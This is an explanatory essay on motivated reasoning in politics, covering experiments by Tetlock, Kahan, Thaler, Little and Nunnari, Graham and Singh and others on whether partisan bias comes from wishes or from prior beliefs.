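The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years asking specialists in world politics for forecasts, then going back to them once the outcomes were known. In 1988, for example, he asked experts on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post on his work, experts who said they were at least 80 per cent certain were right only 45 per cent of the time. Those who had been wrong remained nearly as confident in their theories as those who had been right.

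Tetlock sorted the explanations that experts gave for failed forecasts into seven kinds. The table applies them to an invented forecast that cheaper child care would raise the birth rate within five years.

| Defence | What the forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions were never met | The subsidy was too small to make child care cheap. |
| An outside shock | It was working until the recession. |
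| Almost right | Births would have risen if parliament had passed the second half of the plan, which lost by two votes. |
| Wrong only about the timing | Couples need ten years to adjust. |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast birth rates. |
| The right mistake | It is better to do too much for families than too little. |
| Unlikely things happen | I said 80 per cent, and this was the other 20. |

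Any of these could be true, but some cannot be true of the whole group. If people who say they are at least 80 per cent certain judge their certainty accurately, at most about a fifth of their forecasts should fail. More than half failed, so most of the failures were not bad luck. And an expert who believes that politics is unpredictable shouldn't have been 80 per cent certain.

The experts also used the defences unevenly. Those who had expected the Soviet Union to survive often said they had been almost right, because the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev might have saved it. Those who had forecast its collapse very rarely said they had been almost wrong, although the coup was just as relevant to their forecasts. Some of this difference could be honest, since a person who thought the Soviet state was strong had more reason to think the coup nearly succeeded.

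Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports that experts' politics also predicted their views on what would have happened if history had gone differently. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to believe that Soviet communism could have become much milder if the party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. When Tetlock asked experts to react to imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives, they found more fault with the research if its results contradicted their own account of history.

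Tetlock's later work compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule required them to, given the probabilities they had stated themselves. Collins reports the results in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book of that name. When events surprised them, "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, moved about 59 per cent as far as they should have, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, moved 19 per cent. If an expert's own answers required a drop from 80 to 50 per cent, a typical fox would have stopped at about 62 and a typical hedgehog at about 74. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

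Different priors can't explain this result, because the calculation already includes each expert's prior. An expert might have learned something between the forecast and the follow-up that changed what the outcome meant, but it would be odd if such discoveries nearly always favoured the theory the expert already held.

### Is the divergence reasonable?

People tend to examine a study more closely when it contradicts their views, and so they find more problems with it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended much of this behaviour in a 2008 paper, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. He argued that how strongly a study supports a conclusion depends partly on which other explanations of its result the reader knows about. Suppose a region makes child care free and births don't rise. Ruth, who expected a rise, looks into it and finds that the region's largest employer closed that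 year. Martin, who expected no rise, doesn't look. Ruth now knows a relevant fact that Martin doesn't, and she is right to take it into account. Kelly was not defending people who simply ignore evidence they dislike.

But Ruth also knows how she came by her facts. Say there are ten studies, five on each side, and two on each side have a serious flaw that an hour's reading would reveal. If Ruth spends the hour only on the studies that contradict her, she is left with five in her favour and three against. If she had checked them all, three would be left on each side. She can guess, without reading the five that support her, that about two of them are flawed, and she should allow for that. So Kelly's argument works better for people who have never noticed this habit in themselves than for people who have.

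Ruth's lopsided checking also breaks the rule in standard Bayesian reasoning that a person can't expect to become more confident. If she is 60 per cent confident and next week's study will take her to either 80 or 40, she must think the two equally likely, so that the average is still 60. If she expected to be at 80 next week, she should be more confident already. Yet people can often predict which way their views will drift. Two friends with the same politics, one leaving for a liberal university and the other for a conservative one, could probably guess how their views will differ in four years.

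Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, addresses this harder case. He thinks psychologists are largely right about how people behave. *Why Rational People Polarize* lists the usual findings, for instance that people read mixed evidence as supporting their views and look for arguments that confirm them. But Dorst rejects the claim that this behavior is irrational. He accepts that predictable polarization must be irrational under the standard Bayesian assumptions, whatever people's background beliefs, and argues that those assumptions are wrong because they leave out ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that a person can't be sure how to respond to.

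Dorst's main example is a person trying to complete a word from the letters _E_RT. If she thinks of HEART, she knows that there is a word. If she thinks of nothing, there may be no word or she may have missed it, and she can't tell how much less confident she should be. Dorst argues that her confidence that there is a word can therefore reasonably rise on average over many puzzles. In his experiment, a coin toss decided whether each puzzle had a solution. Heads meant that it did for one group, and tails meant that it did for the other. The groups' beliefs about how the coins had landed drifted apart. Looking for a flaw in a study is similar, because finding one is clear evidence and finding none is ambiguous. A person who looks for flaws mainly in studies she disagrees with will become surer of her own view.

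A critic could answer that people who know how good they are at the puzzles have no excuse for drifting. If half the puzzles have solutions and Ruth finds half of those, then failing to find a word should lower her confidence that there is one from 50 per cent to 33. She will be certain a quarter of the time and at 33 per cent the rest of the time, so her average confidence stays at 50. Dorst can reply that people seldom know their success rate, least of all with flaws in research, and that a vague feeling that there is a word may be some evidence for one. The experiment can't settle this, because both sides expect the drift it found.

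Even if Dorst is right about each search, Ruth still chooses which studies to examine. She can usually predict that examining only the ones that contradict her will favor her theory, and she could avoid this by spending an hour on each side. She may fail to do so simply because only surprising results make her curious, not because she wants to protect her theory.

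## How the wish for a conclusion bends reasoning, and how experiments detect it

We couldn't tell by watching Ruth read whether a wish for a particular conclusion influenced which studies she checked. Psychologists long had the same problem with the people in their experiments. Some newer experiments try to cancel out the effect of people's prior beliefs, so that any remaining bias must come from the wish.

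### The older experiments

In the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked participants how their views had changed and how good the research in each study was. The studies were fictitious, and *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that they came in two versions, with the same methods but opposite results. On average, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the research more highly when the result agreed with them.

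The legal scholar Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, notes two weaknesses. The only evidence that participants' beliefs had hardened was that they said so. They had also just stated their opinions on a contentious issue, and may have denied being swayed because they didn't want those opinions to look uninformed.

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published a study of how people respond to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. According to Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Taber and Lodge describe three tendencies. People look for information that supports what they already think, judge it to be stronger, and put more effort into arguing against the rest. Ditto and his colleagues left this study out of their analysis because the essays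 on the two sides differed considerably in content, so people's ratings may partly have reflected those differences.

Kahan later ran a well-known experiment with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, in which about 1,100 Americans read a small table of figures. Some participants learned that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream. Others learned that they came from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. One version looked like this:

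| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban (223 out of 298) and in 84 per cent of the cities without one (107 out of 128), so the cities without a ban did better, although the large 223 makes the ban look successful. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to get the answer right. With the gun ban, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were good with numbers. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively.

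The claim that skill makes partisans more biased has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, gave Americans imperfect but informative hints about the answers to political questions and compared their final beliefs with those required by Bayes' rule. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with beliefs closer to the Bayesian ones, and there was little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias. Neither study shows that partisans are free of bias.

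### Wishes or priors?

Sometimes two explanations of behaviour predict the same observations, so the observations can't show which is right. Researchers call this observational equivalence, and Druckman and McGrath argue that it affects most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. Suppose a Republican reads that scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and doesn't change his mind. He may not want it to be true, or he may want the truth but sincerely distrust climate scientists, in which case the report gives him little reason to change his mind. To show a directional motive, a researcher has to show that the person wants to reach a particular conclusion and that this affects how he treats the information. Druckman and McGrath say that studies rarely do this. They conclude that there is little clear evidence either way, not that motivated reasoning is rare.

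In another 2020 paper, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make the same complaint about the two most common experimental designs. One describes the same study with either a welcome or an unwelcome result, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did. The other describes the same policy as backed by either the reader's own party or the opposing one. Both changes affect more than the reader's wishes.

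In the first design, changing a study's result also changes how well the study fits the reader's other beliefs. A poor fit can be a fair reason to trust the study less, as it was for the child care campaigner. In the second design, a voter who usually agrees with her party can reasonably take its support for a policy as a sign that she would like the policy if she studied it.

Two parties may move further apart after reading the same evidence even if nobody's reasoning is biased. Kahan shows this with three invented Democrats and three invented Republicans who read a study on climate change. All six agree that the study's result is three times as likely if humans are the main cause of warming as if they are not. Two of the Republicans had already read the study, so it gives them no new reason to change their views.

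| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donny (Democrat) | 67% | 86% |
| Dave (Democrat) | 91% | 97% |
| Daphne (Democrat) | 33% | 60% |
| Rita (Republican) | 1% | 3% |
| Ron (Republican) | 9% | 9% |
| Rose (Republican) | 67% | 67% |

Before the study, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans thought that humans were probably the main cause. Afterwards, all three Democrats thought so, but still only one Republican did. A poll would show that the gap had doubled, even though nobody had distorted the evidence.

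Many studies of how people judge causes are open to the same doubt. Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute (2018), in *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, gave participants in Spain and Britain information about how a city had done under left-wing and right-wing governments. The information did not support any link between the party in power and the city's progress, but people on the left thought the left-wing party had been more successful, and people on the right tended to think the opposite. They may have wanted their own side to look good, or they may have started out expecting it to govern better and given too little weight to the figures. Either explanation would also predict the results of Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), who found in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* that 840 British adults rated the same arguments about immigration as stronger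 or weaker depending on their attitude to immigrants.

Some psychologists think the older studies show more than this. Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, point out that Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio but not a way to arrive at that ratio. Someone who judged studies solely by whether she agreed with them could never discover that she was wrong. They also compare these experiments with studies in which people mark an essay lower when they think a woman wrote it, which nobody would accept as sensible reasoning.

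The first point is right about a person who judges a study only by its conclusion, but people can give their priors some weight and still learn, as the campaigner did when she became somewhat less sure of her theory. The comparison with essays is also imperfect, because a marker can read the whole essay, while a participant who reads a short summary of a study has to guess how well the researchers did the parts it leaves out. A surprising result is some evidence about how well they did them.

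A better approach is to change people's motives while keeping the information the same. Bolsen and his colleagues did this in one of the few such experiments on climate policy, described by Druckman and McGrath. They asked people about a 2007 American energy law and told some of them that one of the parties supported it. Some were also told that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, to make them care about accuracy, and others that they would have to justify their party allegiance. Those who expected to justify their opinion ignored the endorsements. Without that instruction, people supported the law when their own party did and opposed it when the other party did. This suggests that the motive mattered, but people who expect to defend their party may answer as loyal supporters, whatever they think privately.

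### A message with nothing to learn from it

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found a way to cancel out people's priors exactly. In one question, participants learned that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the figure for 2016. He asked for their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

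Suppose a participant answers 50. She then sees a message that reads either "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 50" or "The answer is less than your previous guess of 50". The message comes from either True News, whose messages are always right, or Fake News, whose messages are always wrong, and she doesn't know which. She rates the chance that it came from True News on a scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. Honest ratings give her the best chance of winning a $10 bonus.

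If the message is "greater", a Bayesian would reason like this:

- True News sends "greater" when the answer is above 50. She thinks the chance of that is 1/2.
- Fake News sends "greater" when the answer is below 50. She thinks the chance of that is also 1/2.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives her no information about the source, and neither would "less". Her political views make no difference, because her median already reflects them. A participant convinced that violence soared under Obama might have answered 70, and for her "greater than 70" would be just as uninformative. A participant who initially thought True News and Fake News equally likely should give every message 5 out of 10.

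Someone with a wish may not. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the murder rate to have gone up under Obama and Democrats would like it to have gone down. He describes such a person with Bayes' rule plus one extra term. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, which gives

log odds after = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (M(true) − M(fake))

The odds are that the message came from True News rather than Fake News. M(true) and M(fake) are how much the person would like it to be from True News and from Fake News. φ measures how strongly her wishes affect her rating, and is zero for a Bayesian. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the middle term, its logarithm, is zero. If her rating changes with the content of the message, only the last term can explain the change.

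Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans, on nine political topics including crime, refugees, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws. On average, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics taken separately, and larger for people with stronger party feelings. A second experiment a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

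The effect of the wish is easier to judge as a likelihood ratio. For someone who starts at even odds, a gap of 9.1 points means rating welcome messages at about 54.5 per cent and unwelcome ones at about 45.5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would have the same effect. The invented study of child care prices was stronger, with a ratio of about 1.7, but a study counts only once, while a wish might affect every report a person reads. If the wish had the same effect each time, ten reports would multiply their odds by about six.

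Thaler also asked three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Compared with messages on neutral topics, participants trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more and messages against it about 5 points less. On the political topics, they also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they preferred. For example, when someone who prefers a high answer guesses too high, True News sends "less" and Fake News sends "greater". The false message was therefore usually the more agreeable one.

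Thaler checked whether participants could have produced the gap by misunderstanding the task. Giving an average instead of a median would matter only for people with lopsided beliefs, and the gap was about the same among people whose beliefs were symmetrical. People who were merely cheering for their party should have done so in their first guess and had no reason to move it further. But when Thaler allowed a second guess, people were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. He could not completely rule out that participants guessed hastily at first and then moved towards their party's view as they thought more. However, they didn't spend longer on messages that suited their party, which makes this less likely.

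Thaler removed all the real information from the messages so that only wishes could matter. News about crime or birth rates usually does contain some information. His experiment shows that wishes can move beliefs when the evidence doesn't favor either side, but not how much they matter when there is good evidence on one side.

### Partisans of Spain and Greece

Another way to deal with priors is to give people a new loyalty at random. Democrats and Republicans already know different things before an experiment starts, so it is hard to tell whether loyalty or knowledge explains their answers. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) avoided this problem in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took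 a phony personality test that seemed to place them in Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers had split them at random, with some in no team. Random assignment would make the teams roughly equal in what they already knew about the two countries.

Participants then judged whether a series of statements was true. Some flattered Spain, such as one that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece. The researchers used signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people tell true statements from false ones from how willing they are to accept statements in general. Invented figures for one participant show the difference:

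| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters her team | 70% | 50% |
| Flatters the other team | 50% | 30% |

She is equally good at telling true from false in both rows. But she needs less persuading to accept a statement that flatters her team, so her acceptance threshold is lower. Hubeny and his colleagues found this pattern: people had lower thresholds for statements that suited the team they had been in for only a few minutes, even though the teams didn't differ in prior knowledge.

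The test may have given participants some information as well as a loyalty. A person who knows she is hard-working, and who has just learned that she resembles the Spanish, has a small reason to believe that the Spanish are hard-working, though it is hard to see how the resemblance could help her judge a statement about Nobel Prizes. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. Still, if a loyalty this trivial can change what people accept, lifelong political loyalties probably can too.

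### Who endorses it, and who has to argue for it

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They used the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same belief whatever order she receives her evidence in. If she learns two independent things, then

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

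and swapping the two ratios doesn't change the product. The order shouldn't matter even when one piece of information changes the meaning of the other, as long as she has both in the end. A wish might make it matter. Someone who learns early on which conclusion she would like can filter everything that follows, while someone who learns it at the end has already read the rest without a filter.

Their first experiment used six real proposals that American states had put to a public vote, such as a 2024 proposal to bring ranked-choice voting to Colorado. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could show 1,500 participants a list of supporters from either party without lying to them. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, and half the time the reason came before the list.

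Many of the usual signs of bias appeared. People found a reason more persuasive when it agreed with their first opinion. They also rated their chance of voting for the proposal about 12 points higher when the politicians listed as supporters came from their own party rather than the other one. This was more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of a reason against. But the endorsements had no more influence when people saw them before the reasons. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point. Whatever made people follow their party here did not change how they treated the reasons they read next.

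In the second experiment, 1,500 participants each wrote a persuasive argument about three of the proposals, with a bonus if the researchers preferred it to another participant's. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against. They also decided whether she learned her side before or after reading four short pieces of information about the proposal. At the end, participants said how likely they would be to vote for each proposal themselves.

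Participants who learned their side late were about 7 points more likely to support the proposal if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. Among those who learned it early, the gap was nearly 12 points. Writing the argument could explain the 7 points, because people who spend time finding reasons for a proposal may come to think better of it even without wishing for a particular conclusion. The extra 5 points are harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same kinds of information and the same task, only in a different order.

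The researchers also asked people for their opinion after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue for the proposal moved about 2 points in its favour relative to people who knew they would argue against it. This accounts for roughly half the effect of learning one's side early. People were also more likely to use a helpful fact in their argument if they had known it was helpful when they read it. They weren't clearly better at remembering helpful facts, so the evidence for selective memory is weak. The researchers had not planned in advance to test how opinions changed or which facts people used, and they call the results suggestive.

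Order can also affect people because they tend to remember the first and last items in a list best. To allow for this, the researchers always put the endorsement or the assigned side either first or last in both experiments. Only the experiment that involved arguing produced an effect.

### Why the results differ

The first experiment by Little and Nunnari tested something narrower than the others, so its result conflicts with theirs less than it seems to. Thaler asked about subjects that partisans had cared about for years. Few people have strong feelings about ranked-choice voting in Colorado, and learning that two Democrats support it probably gives another Democrat only a faint wish for it to be a good idea. Little and Nunnari had to choose proposals that either party could credibly be said to support, which ruled out subjects like an abortion ban. The statements about Spain and Greece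 were also new to participants, but each one directly praised a team.

The order test also detects only wishes that begin during the experiment and affect what people read next. It would miss a participant who arrived wanting a proposal to pass, because she would carry that wish into both orders. It would also miss one who changed her mind about the earlier reasons once she learned who supported the proposal. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that any party label makes people twist what they read next, but it provides little evidence about people who already have a stake in the answer.

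Together, the experiments suggest that wishes have a moderate effect on reasoning when people care about the answer or are working for one side. Commentators on falling birth rates often meet both conditions, and many argue in public for reasons beyond finding the cause. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, though they studied only members of the public.

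People who look for a single cause may be more prone to wishful reasoning. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, the economist Qiao (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which several rival models could explain the same observations and participants were sometimes paid more if a particular answer was true. Most participants roughly followed Bayes' rule and averaged over the models. A sizeable minority picked the model that fitted best and ignored the rest. The payment raised the minority's belief in the profitable answer by about 8 points and had almost no effect on the people who averaged.

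An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the figures on births have a 50 per cent chance of appearing if housing is the cause and a 48 per cent chance if culture is, and a reader initially thinks the two equally likely. If she weighs both explanations by how well they fit, she gives culture a 49 per cent chance of being the cause. Now suppose she wishes culture were the cause, and so overrates its fit at 50.4 per cent. Her confidence in culture rises by only about a point. A reader who always picks the best fit would switch from housing to culture because of the same error. When several causes fit a trend about equally well, as they often do, a small wish can decide which one such a reader names.

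### Are left and right equally biased?

When Ditto and his colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website about morality, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. Psychologists have also disagreed about whether one side is more biased. Some have linked conservatism to traits such as dogmatism and a need for order, which could make conservatives less open to unwelcome information. Others have argued that everyone defends the beliefs that matter to them, so that each side is biased about different things.

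To test this, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. The bias, measured as the correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The difference was not significant. With a correlation of this size, the typical rating of welcome information was higher than about two thirds of the ratings of unwelcome information.

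Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that researchers had picked the topics for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also argued that the experiments don't measure irrational bias, since it is reasonable to judge new information in light of one's existing beliefs. They think other research shows that good habits of reasoning are more common among liberals, at least in present-day American politics.

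In their reply, Ditto et al. say that most of the experiments were not designed to compare liberals with conservatives, and many did not report separate results for them. That makes it less likely that the experimenters were aiming for equal results. The experiments covered substantial topics, including abortion, gun control, welfare, immigration, global warming and taxes. Ditto et al. add that researchers who are mostly liberal might just as easily have chosen topics that made conservatives look bad. Neither Ditto et al. nor their critics have evidence about why the researchers chose the topics they did.

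The second objection is more serious. If these experiments cannot separate wishes from priors, they can't show that conservatives and liberals are equally biased, or that either side is worse. The newer designs are more useful here, and so far they have not found much difference. Little and Nunnari found similar results for supporters of the two parties. Thaler found a hint that Democrats were more biased, but he thought his sample might explain it, since its Republicans were less keen on President Trump than Republicans in a Gallup poll from the same weeks.

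Other recent studies, using methods closer to the older ones, found similar results. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports that people across parties and levels of education favoured news that suited their politics. The bias was larger for real news than for fake news, which means that people were more likely to reject an unwelcome truth than to accept a welcome falsehood. The people most confident that their own side was unbiased were the most biased. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a study in Germany, found only weak and inconsistent links between bias and political knowledge or schooling. People's political values predicted their bias better than their party did, and people with a left-leaning or right-leaning bias about climate change tended to lean the same way about security.

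Equal bias would not make the two sides equally accurate. Suppose liberals and conservatives both overrate welcome evidence by the same amount. On a question where the truth suits liberals, conservatives will end up further from it, and the reverse will happen where the truth suits conservatives. Someone who counts only the first kind of question will conclude that conservatives are more biased. The 51 experiments can't show how often each kind of question comes up, because the experimenters wrote the information and made it equally welcome to both sides.

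## Agreeing on what happened and disagreeing on why

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged whether a statement was true or a study was sound. In political arguments, both sides often accept that the economy grew or that crime rose but disagree about who or what was responsible.

By 2019 the American economy had been growing for ten years, first under Barack Obama and then under Donald Trump. In a survey reported by Fortune (2019), nearly six in ten Republicans credited Trump, and nearly 45 per cent of Democrats credited Obama. Only 17 per cent of the public thought that neither man had anything to do with it. Caddick and Rottman (2019), in *Politically Motivated Causal Evaluations of Economic Performance*, quote Obama asking supporters to remember "when this recovery started", and Trump's chief economic adviser promising that historians would see a turning point at Trump's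 election. Both sides could be partly right, since growth can begin under one president and speed up under the next.

People can also change whom they credit or blame when the news changes. According to AP's *Trump says it's Biden's economy, but businesses and economists beg to differ* (2025), Trump said in January 2024, a year before he returned to office, that the stock market was rising because investors liked his lead in the polls. When the market fell in spring 2025, he blamed Joe Biden. Quartz's *Trump voters say it's his economy now* describes polls in which Trump's voters at first tended to hold Biden responsible for the current economy and later held Trump responsible. Kamala Harris's voters had held Trump responsible from the first poll in March.

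Political scientists use the term selective attribution for cases where people agree on outcomes but credit their own side for the good ones and blame the other side for the bad ones. In these cases, better statistics may settle whether a trend is real without resolving the disagreement about its cause.

### Good and bad news about the economy

The political scientist Martin Bisgaard first studied this in Britain, using 71 monthly surveys from 2004 to 2010, a period that included the financial crisis. Almost everyone came to accept that the economy had worsened. Supporters of the governing Labour party then held the government less responsible for the economy, while its opponents held it more responsible.

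Many things besides the economy changed during those years, so Bisgaard turned to experiments. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan‐Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four, in which people in Denmark and the United States read either good or bad news about economic growth. These appear to be the same four listed in his doctoral dissertation, *Perceiving the Unobservable* (Bisgaard, 2016), three in Denmark with 796, 653 and 499 participants and one in the United States with 1,310. In all four, supporters and opponents of the government changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they still credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure.

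Bisgaard also showed participants credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible. These did little to reduce the difference, because people rated the same arguments differently depending on the news. A Democrat with a Democratic president, for instance, might find the argument that presidents cannot control the economy persuasive in a recession but weak in a boom. Some participants answered open questions that did not ask about the president or government, and many still volunteered an explanation that suited their side. This makes it less likely that the survey's wording prompted these explanations.

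Party leaders influence whether partisans on opposing sides agree on the facts. In May 2010 Denmark's centre-right government, which had not been treating the budget deficit as a problem, announced spending cuts to contain the public debt. Bisgaard and a colleague used data from a panel of people who answered the same questions before and after the announcement. Government supporters were at first less worried about the deficit than opposition supporters, but they became more worried after the announcement, and the gap almost disappeared. An experiment that randomly showed people statements from the parties gave similar results. So people are probably more likely to agree on a trend, and to argue only about its cause, when politicians on both sides accept the figures.

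### The pandemic

The political scientists Matthew Graham and Shikhar Singh studied selective attribution as it developed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed 3,748 Americans, about 600 on each of six Sundays from 8 March to 12 April 2020. Over those weeks, confirmed American cases rose from about 500 to more than 500,000.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar estimates of the number of cases and deaths each week. Their sense of the threat rose by nearly a point on a five-point scale in both parties, although the parties stayed about half a point apart. They also started avoiding contact with others and buying masks at about the same time. But Democrats' blame of Trump for the pandemic rose by nearly a quarter of the scale, while Republicans' rose by less than a tenth.

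People may just have been repeating what their party's leaders were saying. To check whether the news alone could produce the pattern, Graham and Singh ran three experiments. They randomly gave each participant four short news items, either encouraging or discouraging, on subjects such as cases, deaths and testing. None mentioned the government or a politician. Participants then rated how well the country was doing and how responsible the president was for that. The table gives the effect of reading good news instead of bad, in points on a 100-point scale.

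| | Country's performance: Republicans | Country's performance: Democrats | President's responsibility: Republicans | President's responsibility: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, under Trump (1,059 people) | +16.3 | +17.3 | +6.0 | −7.0 |
| October 2020, under Trump (2,504 people) | +17.5 | +16.5 | +9.9 | −5.9 |
| December 2021, under Biden (4,484 people) | +12.8 | +13.8 | −4.0 | +2.7 |

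Good news improved both parties' ratings of the country by almost the same amount. But it made Republicans hold Trump more responsible and Democrats hold him less responsible, and the pattern reversed under Biden. The effects on responsibility were about a fifth to a half as large as those on the ratings, so most people's view of the president's role did not change much.

### Loyalty, or a view of who is competent

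Almost every earlier study had treated selective attribution as clear evidence of motivated reasoning. Graham and Singh objected that this ignores observational equivalence: different prior beliefs about competence, meaning how likely the person in charge is to get good results, could produce the same pattern.

Their argument follows from the laws of probability. If a president is competent, good results are more likely when he is responsible for them than when he isn't, so good news is a sign that he was responsible and bad news is a sign that something else was. The reverse is true for an incompetent president. People reason the same way about cooks, suspecting the oven when a good cook serves a burnt dinner.

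Some invented figures show how it works. Nora and Owen both think there is an even chance that the president's decisions determined how the country did, and an even chance that luck did. If it was luck, they think good and bad results were equally likely. Nora thinks the president is competent, so if his decisions determined the result, she thinks it had an 80 per cent chance of being good. Owen thinks he is incompetent and puts that chance at 20 per cent. Nora's belief that the president was responsible, after a good result, is then

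(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

The same sum gives the other figures in the table.

| Chance that the president was responsible | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 62% | 29% |
| Owen | 29% | 62% |

Nora and Owen agree about the result but draw opposite conclusions about the president, although neither is engaging in wishful thinking. The same reasoning could apply to causes other than politicians. Someone who thinks that welfare programmes usually do harm has a reason to suspect them when a trend is bad and to look elsewhere when it is good. This reasoning could also explain why Bisgaard's participants changed their minds about the same arguments, since the news would affect how plausible they were.

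Graham and Singh found some support for their account in older data on people whose opinion of the government did not match their party loyalty. In a 1998 survey, 67 per cent of Republicans approved of how Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was handling the economy. If anything, Republicans who thought the economy was doing well held Clinton more responsible for it, as Democrats did, whereas party loyalty should have led them to hold him less responsible. In Denmark, under a centre-left government, supporters of left-wing parties outside the government assigned responsibility much as its own supporters did, although their parties had no record in office to protect.

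They also tested the two accounts directly. Before the second and third experiments, participants answered three questions about their attachment to a party, such as whether they say "we" when they talk about it, and three about the president's competence. In the 2020 experiment, good news raised the responsibility participants assigned to Trump by 22 points more among those with the highest opinion of his competence than among those with the lowest. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the effect of party attachment was about a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. The results for Biden were similar, with a difference of 15 points for competence. Within each party, strongly attached people were no more selective than weakly attached people.

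In the third experiment, the researchers asked some participants to consider the questions from various perspectives and told them they would have to justify their answers. They copied this from experiments by Bolsen and his colleagues, in which a similar instruction had stopped people following their party's endorsements. This time, the gap between the parties was about 7 points, and the instruction's estimated effect on it was zero. But the margin of error was about 4 points either way, so the instruction could have removed around half of the gap without the researchers detecting it.

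Graham and Singh admit that they did not assign beliefs about competence at random, so the comparison with party attachment can't show that those beliefs caused the difference. They also tested only the last step, when a person reads some news and decides who was responsible. Her wishes may have affected how she came to think the president competent in the first place. The measures of competence beliefs and party attachment also overlap. Under Trump the correlation between them was 0.75, and one of the competence questions asked whether Biden or Trump was more competent, which a loyal partisan could easily treat as a question about which side to support. The researchers say it would be premature to rule out motivated reasoning. The experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece is a reason to agree, since its participants had no record of the teams' competence to go on.

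If Graham and Singh are right, selective attribution can still make beliefs hard to change. Each time Nora blames a bad result on luck, her opinion of the president falls less, so she blames the next one on luck too. A voter could start with a reasonable impression of which party governs well and end up with an opinion that hardly any result could change.

### The same graphs with the names changed

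Caddick and Rottman tried a different way of removing the influence of people's existing beliefs. The day before the 2018 American midterm elections, they recruited about 400 people, half liberal and half conservative. Participants saw graphs of four economic measures since 1977, including government debt and the share of people in the labour force, with the party in power marked on them. Half of the participants saw the real names. The others saw the same lines on graphs supposedly from an alien society a thousand years from now, governed by parties called the Zerricks and the Gnups.

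After seeing the graphs, participants rated on a seven-point scale which party was better for the economy. Liberals and conservatives who judged the aliens gave similar answers, and the gap of 0.28 standard deviations was not statistically significant. With the real names, the gap was 2.13 standard deviations.

The graphs did change some minds. People who were given the real names answered the question before and after seeing the graphs, and the gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by about 0.8 points. The researchers found no sign that unwelcome data made people hold their views more strongly.

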